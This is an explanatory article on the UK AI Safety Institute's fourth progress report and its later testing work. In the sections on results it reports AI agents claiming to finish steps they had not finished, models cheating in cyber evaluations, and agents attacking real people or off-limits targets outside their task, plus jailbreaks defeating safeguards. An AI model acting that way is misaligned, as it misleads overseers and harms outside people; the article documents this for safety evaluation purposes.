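# The UK AI Safety Institute's Fourth Progress Report (May 2024)

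## What the report is and who produced it

The "Fourth progress report" is a short public account of work by the UK AI Safety Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and for weaknesses in their protections. AISI's chair, Ian Hogarth, wrote it in the first person. It was published on 20 May 2024 for the AI Seoul Summit, an international meeting that the UK and South Korea co-hosted and that opened the next day. *Fourth Progress Report Towards Ambitions of the AI Safety Institute* (Buckley, 2024), a 21 May summary for the trade association techUK, gives the publication date.

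The report's title varies slightly, but on AISI's own website it is "Fourth progress report", so the safest form to cite is the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024), which uses the body's current name. The previous report appeared on gov.uk, the government's central website, on 5 February 2024 as Hogarth's *AI Safety Institute: third progress report* (2024). AISI's site also has a copy, titled *Third progress report*, which suggests that the longer form is gov.uk's style rather than the series's. Gov.uk holds the first three reports, but searches there turn up no copy of the fourth, probably because Hogarth was using it to launch AISI's "brand-new website", the new home for its job adverts, blog posts and updates.

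Hogarth announced the first public results from AISI's tests of AI models, an open-source software library for running such tests, and an interim international report on the science of AI safety. He also announced a planned office in San Francisco and a partnership with Canada's AI safety institute, and said the technical team had more than 30 people, with Jade Leung as Chief Technology Officer. Michelle Donelan, then the Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology, was due to present a programme in Seoul to make society more resilient to AI risks, which Hogarth previewed.

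The Fourth Progress Report is AISI's account of itself, so the staff numbers below and claims such as having "one of the largest safety evaluation teams globally" come from AISI. Gov.uk labelled the earlier reports "Independent report", although their author chaired the body they describe.

### From taskforce to institute

AISI began as a taskforce on foundation models, the large general-purpose AI models that underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT. The government announced the taskforce in April 2023. That June it appointed as chair Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor who had co-written the annual State of AI report since 2018. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers promised an initial £100 million and said that he would report directly to the Prime Minister and the Technology Secretary. The body took the name Frontier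 AI Taskforce on 7 September 2023. In its first progress report, published the same day, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said it was needed because a neutral third party had to develop the tests of advanced AI, or companies would be "marking their own homework".

The UK held the first global AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Governments including those of the US and China signed a declaration on AI risks, and leading AI companies agreed to let governments test their next models before and after release. On the second day, Rishi Sunak's government made the taskforce permanent as the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth still its chair (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*).

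AISI was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT's founding policy paper for the institute, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), gave it the mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. AISI was to evaluate advanced systems, do basic safety research, and pass information between companies, governments and the public. It would not be a regulator, declare any system "safe", or be responsible for decisions about release.

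AISI therefore had no legal power to make a company hand over a model, and it still has none. On AISI's first anniversary, in November 2024, its director and its Chief Technology Officer wrote that the government intended to put it on a statutory footing, which would give it "power and independence" (Ilott and Leung, *Our First Year*). But when an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the reply began with the government's view that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use (Clark, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In August 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out legislation (eWeek, *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, 2026). On 18 November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still counted the lack of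 statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in the UK's framework (*Guardrails for growth*, 2026).

Hogarth brought the practice of publishing progress reports from business. "Effective start-ups send regular updates to investors," he wrote in the second report, for the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), on 30 October 2023. The reports also served as recruitment notices, and all four contain an appeal for researchers to apply.

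### The terms it uses

Hogarth used a few specialist terms with little explanation. One is "frontier model", which means one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The government's science office, GO-Science (2023), defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the abilities of today's most advanced ones. The standard therefore rises as models improve, and the frontier models of May 2024 are now far below it. DSIT admitted that the term was contested, and it also let AISI examine systems built for one task if they could do great harm.

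An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how well its protections work, and it doesn't result in a pass or fail. It might be a long list of questions with known answers, or an expert might spend hours trying to get dangerous help from the model. Pre-deployment testing means running evaluations before the developer releases the model to the public, while the developer can still fix a problem or delay the launch.

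The results that AISI published with the report come from an April 2024 exercise on models that anyone could already use. Hogarth wrote that AISI had also tested a frontier model before its release, but he did not name the model or give any findings. He promised to "share more in due course".

Safeguards are the training and other measures that make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request for help with a weapon. A jailbreak is an input that gets around these safeguards, for example by presenting the request as part of a story. AISI's testers found that even basic jailbreaks worked. An agent is a model set up to take a series of actions towards a goal, such as searching the web or running code, whereas a chatbot only answers. Hogarth described agents as "AI that can do things for you". He expected them to be AISI's next large subject, because an agent might carry out parts of a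 crime for somebody instead of only supplying knowledge, as a chatbot would.

### The staff

When Hogarth arrived in June 2023, DSIT had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher. This was Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his PhD that April to advise Donelan on AI policy. At first Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience at the frontier of AI, and later he gave headcounts as well. The four reports contain these figures:

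| Date | Technical researchers | Combined years of frontier AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 1 | 3 |
| September 2023 | not given | over 50 |
| October 2023 | not given | 150 |
| February 2024 | 23 | 168 |
| May 2024 | over 30 | not given |

The first row covers the whole department and the others cover only Hogarth's team, so the rise from one to thirty slightly overstates the team's growth. Total years of experience is also an odd measure, because a few veterans can raise it a lot. Hogarth called it "our core KPI" (key performance indicator) in February 2024, when its growth had already slowed sharply, and left it out of the May report.

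In the second report, Hogarth said the taskforce's biggest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government, because pay in the field had "ballooned" and the leading companies offered prestige and a chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," he wrote.

In February 2024 he set a target of 50 to 60 technical researchers by the end of the year, which the fourth report does not repeat. On his figures, the team gained about eight people in the fifteen weeks between the two reports. At that pace it would have reached the high forties by the end of December, just short of 50. It is unclear whether AISI met the target, because Ilott and Leung gave no headcount in their anniversary review and AISI does not appear to have published one for the end of 2024.

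Hogarth named three research directors in May 2024:

- Yarin Gal, who leads a machine learning group at Oxford, had been the first to take the title, in September 2023, and kept his university post.
- Geoffrey Irving came from Google DeepMind, where he had led the Scalable Alignment Team, and had earlier worked at OpenAI. His best-known idea is "debate", a proposal for supervising AI systems more capable than people by having them argue against each other in front of a human judge.
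- Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, joined to lead the work on AI's effects on society.

Some people had also left. David Krueger, a Cambridge academic who helped set up the taskforce, had returned to academia and advocacy by February 2024. Rumman Chowdhury, whom Hogarth had announced as a research director only in October 2023, had agreed with AISI to find "other ways of collaborating".

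Jade Leung joined in October 2023 from OpenAI, where she had led work on the governance of artificial general intelligence. Her doctoral thesis was also on AI governance. This background is less common for a Chief Technology Officer than engineering, but it fits a body whose tests are meant to inform policy.

AISI's external advisory board dates from September 2023. The fourth report names three of its members: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian deep learning pioneer and Turing Award winner; Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency; and Matt Collins, a deputy national security adviser. The original board also included Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher formerly at OpenAI, and Helen Stokes-Lampard, a practising family doctor. Bengio also chaired the international science report, for which AISI supplied the secretariat.

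### A startup inside the government

Hogarth described AISI as "a startup inside the government", a phrase he had used almost word for word since the first report. He seems to have meant hiring quickly from outside the civil service, and releasing work early and then improving it. The fourth report uses the language of a software company. Its first half is about building "state capacity", and its second half opens with the heading "…and now we ship" and presents the test results, the software library and the science report as Products 1, 2 and 3.

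The comparison has limits, which the Frontier AI Taskforce had conceded at the outset. The taskforce was functionally part of DSIT. The department's most senior official answered for its spending, ministers answered for it in Parliament, and the usual Treasury controls and conflict-of-interest rules applied. A career official, Ollie Ilott, ran the civil service side as director. He had come from the Prime Minister's private office and had earlier led the Cabinet Office's Covid strategy team. Hogarth did not mention Ilott in the fourth report, and his only comment on obstacles inside government was that he would leave readers "to speculate on the difficulties and bureaucracy we've overcome".

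### Size and leadership since 2024

AISI became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping its initials. In a letter about the change, the UK government stressed national security and announced a new team to work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on criminal misuse of AI.

The institute, now called the AI Security Institute, reports on its website that it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million in funding per financial year. The team has probably about tripled since 2024, even if "technical staff" is a wider category than the "technical researchers" counted then.

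Most of AISI's leaders have changed, though Hogarth is still chair. The director is Henry de Zoete, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister. He followed Adam Beaumont, an interim director from GCHQ, and the encyclopedia entry *AI Security Institute* records Beaumont in the post in early 2026. Nate Burnikell, who has been at AISI since the start, is Chief Strategy Officer. Summerfield is still a research director, now alongside Pawan Mudigonda, previously of Google DeepMind. AISI's list of leaders no longer includes Irving or Gal. Ilott now runs the AI Taskforce in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

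By 2026, Leung had become the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI while keeping her job at AISI. On 23 September 2026, the government announced that she would leave both full-time posts for personal reasons at the end of the month and become AISI's Vice-Chair and a security adviser to the AI Taskforce (Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026)).

It is less clear which department AISI now belongs to. In July 2026 a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, merged DSIT with the Department for Business and Trade, as Civil Service World's *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives 'digital' back to DCMS* (2026) reported. AISI's website still describes it as part of DSIT, while the AI minister, Narayan (2026), writes to Parliament from the Cabinet Office. AISI does have the Prime Minister's attention. On 30 November 2026 it published, at his request, a letter from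 de Zoete and Burnikell that had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. The Prime Minister's Office's announcement that day, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), cited £500 million in new Budget money for testing frontier AI, AI-powered cyber defences and protecting public services, but did not give AISI's share.

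## How the models were tested and what was found

In April 2024, AISI tested five large language models, the type of AI behind chatbots. Its technical post, *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI: May update*, calls them Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow and does not identify their developers. Each developer received the detailed findings for its own model.

The testers graded up to three things, depending on the task: compliance (whether a model went along with a harmful request), correctness (whether its answer was right) and completion (whether it finished a task, such as a coding challenge). AISI used another language model for some of the grading and, where necessary, compared its marks with those of human graders on a sample. AISI ran the tests on Inspect, its own testing software.

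The number of models, the number of attempts and the scoring rule all changed from one area to the next, so the percentages below can't be compared across areas:

| Area | Models | Attempts at each item | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 5 | 3 | Share of puzzles solved at least once |
| Chemistry and biology | 5 | 5 | Average over the attempts |
| Agents | 3 | 10 for short tasks, 5 for long ones | Average over the attempts |
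| Safeguards | 4 | 1 or 5 | First answer, or the most compliant of five |

AISI warned that its work gives no assurance that a model is "safe" or "unsafe". A model that fails a test might pass it with better tools, and a model that answers science questions well might still be little use to a criminal. Outside reviewers had not routinely checked the results, because AISI was still setting up a panel to review its future publications.

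### Cyber attacks

AISI used Capture the Flag puzzles, which are common in security training. The player has to find a string of text, the "flag", by solving a technical problem, such as writing a script or sending the right queries to a server. The flag is the same every time, so a computer can mark the answer without any judgement.

Eighty-three puzzles came from picoCTF, a Carnegie Mellon University competition for high-school students, and 12 came from CSAW, a New York University competition for university students. Each model had a scaffold with a Python interpreter, a command line and a file editor. For the harder puzzles, AISI added the specialist software that a human contestant would have.

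The best models solved more than half of the school-level puzzles. On the university-level set, they could sometimes reverse engineer a file, which means working out what a program does without its original code, but they made no progress on any other type of problem. Cryptography puzzles were the hardest overall.

Public puzzles may be in the data that developers use to train models, so a model might remember a solution. To check for this, AISI had experts write 10 private puzzles. The models did about as well on these as on the public ones, and AISI concluded that leaked solutions were unlikely to explain the results. The check is sensible but weak, because a model that solves six out of ten puzzles could have a true success rate anywhere between about 26% and 88%, and AISI did not say how hard the private puzzles were.

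AISI also admitted that the puzzles are teaching exercises and may miss the skills that matter most in an attack. Each one tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real attacker has to get into a network, move between machines and avoid detection. The results were therefore better evidence of the models' knowledge than of the danger they posed.

### Chemistry and biology

Experts wrote over 600 private questions for the science test, covering basic biology, advanced biology, advanced chemistry, and the automation or outsourcing of biology. Some were written as if by a novice and contained misconceptions that the model had to spot. Others were written as if by a specialist who wanted to work faster. The models answered in their own words, so they could not guess from a list of options.

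AISI compared the models with experts who had PhDs or relevant work experience. The experts could search the web and took up to an hour on each question. Most models did about as well as the experts. Yellow gave incomplete answers more often than the experts, and Green was slightly weaker than them. Purple beat the experts on questions about research ideas in advanced biology. But models sometimes made up function names when asked to write code for laboratory robots.

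The main technical weakness was the grading. The automated grader almost never passed a bad answer: it marked as correct under 1% of the answers that humans had marked incorrect. But it often disagreed with humans about which answers were partly correct. AISI measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that two graders would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

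A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Kappa was 0.52 between the grader and the humans, and 0.8 between the humans themselves. AISI did not publish the chance rate, but if it was 40%, the grader would have agreed with a human on about 71% of answers, and two humans would have agreed on 88%. The grader's weaker agreement with humans makes Yellow's result less certain than it looks, because Yellow fell behind mainly on answers that the grader marked partial or incomplete.

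The comparison group was also small. Two experts answered each basic biology question, three answered each question on chemistry and automation, and 11 people split the advanced biology questions between them. With so few people, finding no difference between a model and the experts does not show that they perform equally well.

AISI's later work suggests that the grading problem was fixable. In September 2024, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen's *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* reported agreement of 0.75 to 0.90 for finished question sets. It used a different statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, which can treat a near miss as less serious than a complete disagreement, so the improvement on 0.52 is probably smaller than it appears. The paper also reported that when AISI paid people a fee per answer plus a bonus for correct ones, some typed a short wrong answer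 to a hard question and moved on. This would lower the human baseline and make models look better by comparison, but the paper did not say whether it affected the April 2024 experts.

A larger limitation is that the questions tested what a model knows, while AISI wanted to find out whether that knowledge helps anybody do harm. In May 2024, AISI said it was running randomised trials to measure how much a model improves people's performance. It has since completed several and described them as slow, expensive and hard to run at scale.

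### Agents

For the agent test, AISI gave models digital tasks, mostly in software engineering, to attempt without human help. It measured difficulty by how long an expert software engineer would need. Short tasks, such as fixing a problem on a Linux machine, would take the engineer less than an hour. Long ones, such as building a web app, could take more than four hours and up to 20. Most of the tasks came from two public collections, GAIA and a set by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. An attempt ended when the model finished or used up its allowance of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. The allowance was 300,000 tokens for a short task and 10 million for a long one.

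Purple and Blue completed 20% to 40% of the short tasks, and Green completed less than 10%. No model completed a long task, although some reached the first milestones. On short tasks, the models usually failed because of small mistakes, such as syntax errors. On long tasks, they made good plans but did not test their work enough or correct early mistakes. Some reported finishing steps they had not finished.

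AISI contradicted itself about whether Green attempted the long tasks. It listed Green among the models that attempted both short and long tasks, but wrote two sentences later that Green was not assessed on the long ones. A copy of the post from the day it was published, AISI (2024), has the same contradiction, so a later edit did not introduce it. This hardly affects the conclusion, since Green would almost certainly have failed, but it is unclear whether "no model completed a long task" refers to two models or three.

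AISI's scaffold scored 25% on GAIA, while the best one then available scored 32%, so a determined user could probably have got better results from the same models. AISI's own test included no tasks between one and four hours long, and the models' limit may well have been in that range.

### Safeguards

The safeguards test covered Red, Purple, Blue and Green. AISI did not explain why it left out Yellow, yet its headline finding was that "all tested LLMs" remained highly vulnerable. (In October 2024, AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* described the whole exercise as covering four models, perhaps for this reason.)

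AISI asked each model harmful questions from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and from a private set about abilities of particular concern. It asked them first directly and then with a jailbreak it had developed for that model. The jailbreaks were basic. They needed only the access that any paying developer has, and software could apply them automatically. AISI tuned each jailbreak on a small group of questions and tested it on different ones, so the results do not just reflect attacks fitted to particular questions.

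Without a jailbreak, most models complied with few of the requests, but Green complied with up to 28% of the private set. With a jailbreak, every model complied with almost every question at least once in five attempts.

Counting compliance "at least once in five" attempts favours the attacker. If a model complies with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it complies at least once is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵. Near-total compliance over five attempts is therefore consistent with an attack that fails half the time, since such an attack would succeed at least once in five about 97% of the time. Repeated attempts also raise the cyber scores, with a 50% chance of solving a puzzle in one attempt becoming 88% over three.

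The attempts may not be independent. If a model always answered half of the questions and always refused the other half, extra attempts would not raise its score above 50%. AISI's result rules out that pattern, because each model answered almost every question at least once. Five attempts also seems a fair standard for judging misuse, since someone who wants a harmful answer can ask again.

A jailbreak might do little harm if it made the model's answers worse. AISI tested for this effect with harmless questions on similar subjects and found no substantial drop in correctness. It did not grade the harmful answers for accuracy, so this evidence is indirect.

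### Later measurements

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 draws on tests of more than 30 models, and AISI published further evaluations throughout 2026. Few of the newer figures can be compared directly with those from April 2024, because AISI replaced tests that had become too easy.

In chemistry and biology, the best models of 2025 scored up to 60% higher than the experts. The experts had scored 38% on the biology questions, which would put the best model at about 61%. The question sets had changed since April 2024, and so presumably had the grader. Stronger evidence comes from a study in which non-experts wrote laboratory protocols for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol compared with those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, for example,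 about 54% of the AI group would have. This study is much closer to what AISI wanted to know in 2024. AISI does not appear to have published a newer comparison with experts in 2026.

AISI now measures safeguards by how long an expert needs to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of harmful request. This time rose from 10 minutes to over seven hours between two models released six months apart. That comparison concerns biological misuse, which companies defend against most heavily, and AISI found much weaker protection elsewhere. It found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks even against the best-defended systems.

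OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures are not comparable with AISI's results, because OpenAI chose the attacks and did not use AISI's five-attempt rule. If the models refused at these rates on each of five independent attempts, GPT-6 Astra would still comply at least once about 36% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol about 93% of the time.

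Cyber abilities have changed the most. AISI now sorts its puzzles into four levels of difficulty, and the student puzzles of April 2024 would fall roughly into the lowest. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task at the highest level, which is meant for people with ten years' experience. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of these tasks, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

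AISI has also moved on to cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, two OpenAI models broke into its hardest range in every completed run. Unlike earlier ranges, this one had no deliberate weak path. According to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and $168 of computing per success. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary user could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was defending the network and that a set-up error gave the model a head start. In July 2026 AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability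 evaluations, so some scores on such tests may overstate skill.

### The forecast about agents

In the fourth report, under the heading "What's next? Maybe agents", Hogarth suggested that the next generation of models might make capable agents possible, but said he was unsure what such agents could do by the end of 2025. His uncertainty was reasonable in May 2024, when the best models failed most tasks of under an hour.

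He was right about the direction, and the change came within the period he mentioned. In AISI's tests, the success rate on software tasks that take a person at least an hour rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. By May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* had reported that Mythos Preview completed all six of its longest cyber tasks, of eight to 12 hours, on every attempt. It had 2.5 million tokens for each task, a quarter of what the 2024 models had for the long tasks, which they all failed. The newer tasks test hacking and the 2024 tasks mostly tested general software work, but this probably explains only a small part of the difference in results.

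Hogarth named cybercrime and the misuse of chemistry and biology among the crimes that agents might assist. The results on cyber ranges support him on cybercrime. The evidence is weaker for chemistry and biology. In 2025, models could find the DNA sequences needed for a plasmid, a circular piece of DNA used in genetic engineering, but they still struggled to design one from start to finish.

He did not discuss agents that do harm without being asked, but the technical post briefly mentioned models "doing things which humans did not intend". In August 2026, AISI disclosed that agents in one of its own cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people outside their task. The agents had internet access so that they would have an attacker's usual tools. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and resumed most of its evaluations around the end of September, after restricting internet access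 and starting to monitor runs in real time (AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026)).

AISI also began to test for this behaviour directly. In its *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), testers gave the model an ordinary cyber evaluation in a full simulation and checked whether it attacked off-limits targets. With the filters that should block such attacks turned off, GPT-6 Astra attacked these targets more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 did.

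## The testing software, the science report and the work abroad

### Inspect

AISI released Inspect, the software it used for its April 2024 tests, for anyone to use free of charge. Hogarth announced the release in the fourth report, shortly after it happened. The AI Security Institute's blog gives the release date as 21 April 2024, while AISI's later accounts give it as May.

A test in Inspect consists of a dataset, a solver and a scorer, according to *UK agency releases tools to test AI model safety*, a copy of a TechCrunch article on techcom.pages.dev. The dataset is the list of questions or tasks, usually with the right answers. The solver puts each item to the model. It may send the question once, or give the model tools and let it work for many steps. The scorer marks each result and combines the marks into an overall score.

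For a Capture the Flag puzzle, for instance, the dataset would contain the puzzle and its flag, the solver would give the model a command line and a file editor, and the scorer would check the model's answer for the flag. A written chemistry answer needs a more complicated scorer, such as a second language model. An evaluator can also change one component and keep the rest, such as by running the same puzzles with a better scaffold to see how much of a model's failure was due to its tools.

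When a test ends, the evaluator has the scores and a detailed log of what the model did. The log is important because a score alone can't show whether a model solved a puzzle or cheated.

Hogarth said he was not sure how common it was for governments to release open-source software. He argued that AI testing needs coordination between countries, companies and universities, and that shared software is one way to get it. If two institutes use the same library, each can rerun the other's tests, and differences in their results are less likely to come from set-up. AISI could also publish the software while keeping its own chemistry and biology questions private. The package listing, AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.224* (2026), shows that Inspect has an MIT licence, which lets companies build it into commercial products without paying or asking permission.

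By November 2024, other governments and some of the leading AI developers were using Inspect, according to Ilott and Leung. That month, AISI released dozens of ready-made tests under the name Inspect Evals. By 2026, when the AI Security Institute published *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, a post about how it runs its tests, the collection had grown to more than 200 tests, and more than 240 people had contributed to the main Inspect library. Apollo Research, a lab that studies deceptive behaviour in AI models, had dropped its own testing software after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR had built its testing platform on Inspect.

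Most of this evidence comes from AISI, which did not name the governments. But Apollo and METR could both write their own software, so their choice of Inspect is a good sign of its quality. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) offer some outside support, writing in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including some in the US. They thought it could become the industry's standard tool if the government kept paying for it, and that this would give British testing firms an advantage.

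AISI has kept adding to its testing software. One addition is a sandboxing toolkit, which AISI said isolates the code an agent runs to limit the agent's access to other systems and data. AISI's *Inspect Cyber* introduced a standard way to set up hacking tests, which teams had often rebuilt from scratch. The Engineering Playbook covers the supporting infrastructure, such as the computers that host large models and the systems that track the cost of each test.

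### The International Scientific Report

The interim International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI came out on 17 May 2024. Governments had agreed at Bletchley Park to commission this review of the research on AI risk. Thirty countries, the EU and the UN sent representatives. Bengio chaired the work, and AISI served as the secretariat.

The science report followed the example of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that periodically reviews climate science for governments. Bengio's team likewise reviewed existing research instead of running new experiments. They covered the abilities and risks of general-purpose AI and technical methods for measuring and reducing those risks. They also set out where scientists disagreed. Experts differed widely about how fast AI would improve and whether people might lose control of it.

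Ilott and Leung called the review independent. Bengio also sat on AISI's advisory board, so the review was not entirely separate from AISI, but so many governments were involved that AISI would have found it hard to steer the conclusions.

Hogarth promised a final version before the AI summit in Paris. It appeared in January 2025, a few weeks before the summit, under the shorter title *International AI Safety Report*. Although the governments had first agreed to a single review, Bengio's team published two brief updates that autumn and a second full edition in February 2026, before the summit in India.

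### The San Francisco office

The San Francisco office was to be AISI's first outside the UK. The government planned to open it in summer 2024, according to its press release of 20 May, which SystemTek reprinted as *UK Government’s trailblazing Institute for AI Safety to open doors* (2024). A research director would lead the first technical team there, and London would remain the headquarters. The government did not name the director or say how many people it planned to hire.

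AISI said it chose San Francisco to recruit from the Bay Area's large pool of AI researchers, to be near the leading labs, and to work more closely with the US government. The first two reasons make sense, because OpenAI and Anthropic both have their headquarters in the city, and many researchers who would consider a government job would not move to London for it. The city was a weaker choice for working with the US institute, whose offices were in Maryland and Colorado, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025).

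Sunak called a general election two days after the announcement, and Labour won it in July. In late August, Coulter reported for Reuters, citing one unnamed source close to DSIT, that the new government was considering scrapping the office to save money. The staff would have been paid market rates, which he put at more than $100,000 each. The source also said that cutting back on AI safety was an easy way for Labour to look different from the Conservatives.

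It is unclear whether the office ever opened. In September, Greenberg (2024) wrote in *UK to Host New AI Safety Conference in San Francisco* that it had opened "earlier this summer", but a few weeks before, Coulter had described it as still only planned. Greenberg may have had newer information, or may have assumed that the government's May timetable had been met.

The official record fits the second explanation better. On 19 September, the UK government's *UK to bring global AI developers together ahead of AI Action Summit* (2024) announced AISI's San Francisco conference without mentioning an office in the city, although this would have been an obvious place to do so. Ilott and Leung left the office out of their anniversary review two months later. In May 2026, The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described only AISI's offices on Parliament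 Square in London. AISI's current description of itself does not mention San Francisco, and a recent vacancy, the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* (2026), was for London.

Hogarth's promise that people would "soon be able to work for the UK AI Safety Institute in Silicon Valley" is the least well supported of the report's promises. AISI does not appear to have published an opening date, an address or a headcount, and the branch he described probably never existed, though a small office could have opened quietly and closed again, or a few staff could have worked from California.

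### The agreements with the US and Canada

At the start of April 2024, Donelan and the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, signed a memorandum of understanding between the two countries' institutes. Such a document records what governments intend to do and is not normally legally binding. The institutes agreed to test models together, share research and access to models, and exchange staff. The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* says the aim was for them to work "seamlessly" together.

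Joint testing required both institutes to have access to the same models. According to TIME, the US institute secured access to unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The AI Security Institute published the first joint test results on 19 November 2024, for an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the next on 18 December, for OpenAI's o1 model. Both tests took place before the models' release, unlike AISI's April exercise.

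AISI's US partner, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, was to receive about $10 million in 2026, according to The New York Times. AISI's £66 million a year, about $88 million at the exchange rate the newspaper used, is almost nine times as much. But most of the companies are American, which gives the US a different advantage. Despite the memorandum, the White House asked labs in September 2026 to withhold new models from AISI for a time.

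Canada's agreement dates from 20 May 2024, the day of the fourth report. Donelan and the Canadian science minister, François-Philippe Champagne, agreed on staff secondments, shared priority access to the UK's new computing resource and joint research on "systemic AI safety" (UK government, *UK-Canada science of AI safety partnership*, 2024). Hogarth called this a partnership between the two countries' AI safety institutes, but AISI had no working counterpart in Canada that May. Canada had promised money for an institute in April and did not launch it until November.

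The offer of computing power was also less secure than it looked. Hogarth's report cited a £1.5 billion investment in AI computing, but within three months the new government had cancelled £1.3 billion of planned technology spending, including, according to Coulter, £800 million for a supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ministers later revived the Edinburgh project, and AISI now lists priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing resources. It is unclear how much of that computing power Canadian researchers have used, or how many people have gone on secondment.

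In July 2025, Canada's institute joined AISI and other funders in the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their developers intend. The project is a result of the two countries' cooperation, but its subject differs from the one they named for joint research in 2024.

### The network of institutes

Hogarth wanted these two-country agreements to grow into a network. He expected it to bring together work on testing and standards, divide the labour more efficiently and make it simpler for companies to deal with many governments.

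US Commerce Secretary Raimondo announced the launch of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes during the Seoul summit. NIST, the US standards agency that houses the American institute, recorded the announcement in *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). The US hosted the network's first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. The ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. China, which had signed the Bletchley declaration, was not a founding member.

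AISI held its own conference in the city on 21 and 22 November, with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It was for companies that had made safety commitments in Seoul. Sixteen of them had agreed there to publish their plans for managing severe risks, and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not control those risks well enough.

Australia became a member in 2024 but did not open its own institute until 2026, after Leung had visited to advise its government. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre, an Australian think tank, said AISI had become a template for other countries. AISI signed a separate agreement with the Australian institute in May 2026 and issued a joint statement with Germany a month later.

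The network continues as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name drops the word "safety", as the British and American institutes have done in theirs. In July 2025, AISI published the results of a joint exercise in testing agents, which covered fraud, cyber threats and leaks of sensitive information. The network met again in Seoul in July 2026 to work on best practice in evaluation.

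Hogarth's hopes have partly come true. The members run tests together and compare methods, which helps them find out why two laboratories get different results for the same model. There is much less evidence that the network has divided up the work or made things simpler for companies. AISI still negotiates its own access with each developer, and no member can rely on the network to obtain a model.

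### Grants for a more resilient society

Donelan was to present a resilience programme in Seoul. Hogarth's reason for the programme was that many risks come from how people use a model in a particular setting, so testing the model alone will miss them. For example, software that imitates voices is more dangerous where banks identify customers by voice. Banks can reduce that risk by changing how they check identity, whatever the model can do.

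On 22 May 2024, Donelan announced £8.5 million for research on this subject, which the government called systemic AI safety. AISI opened applications on 15 October, after the change of government, and offered up to £200,000 per project to researchers in universities, companies and civil society. It announced 20 awards on 3 April 2025. These could total at most £4 million, less than half of what Donelan had promised. The AI Security Institute's blog shows no second round up to October 2026, and it is unclear what happened to the rest of the money.

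In February 2026 AISI announced the first 60 projects of the Alignment Project. The programme's total funding, including contributions from partners, had by then reached £27 million, nearly seven times the maximum cost of the 20 systemic safety grants. AISI still lists the older subject, societal resilience, among its research areas, and in May 2026 it made the topic part of a new research partnership with Microsoft.

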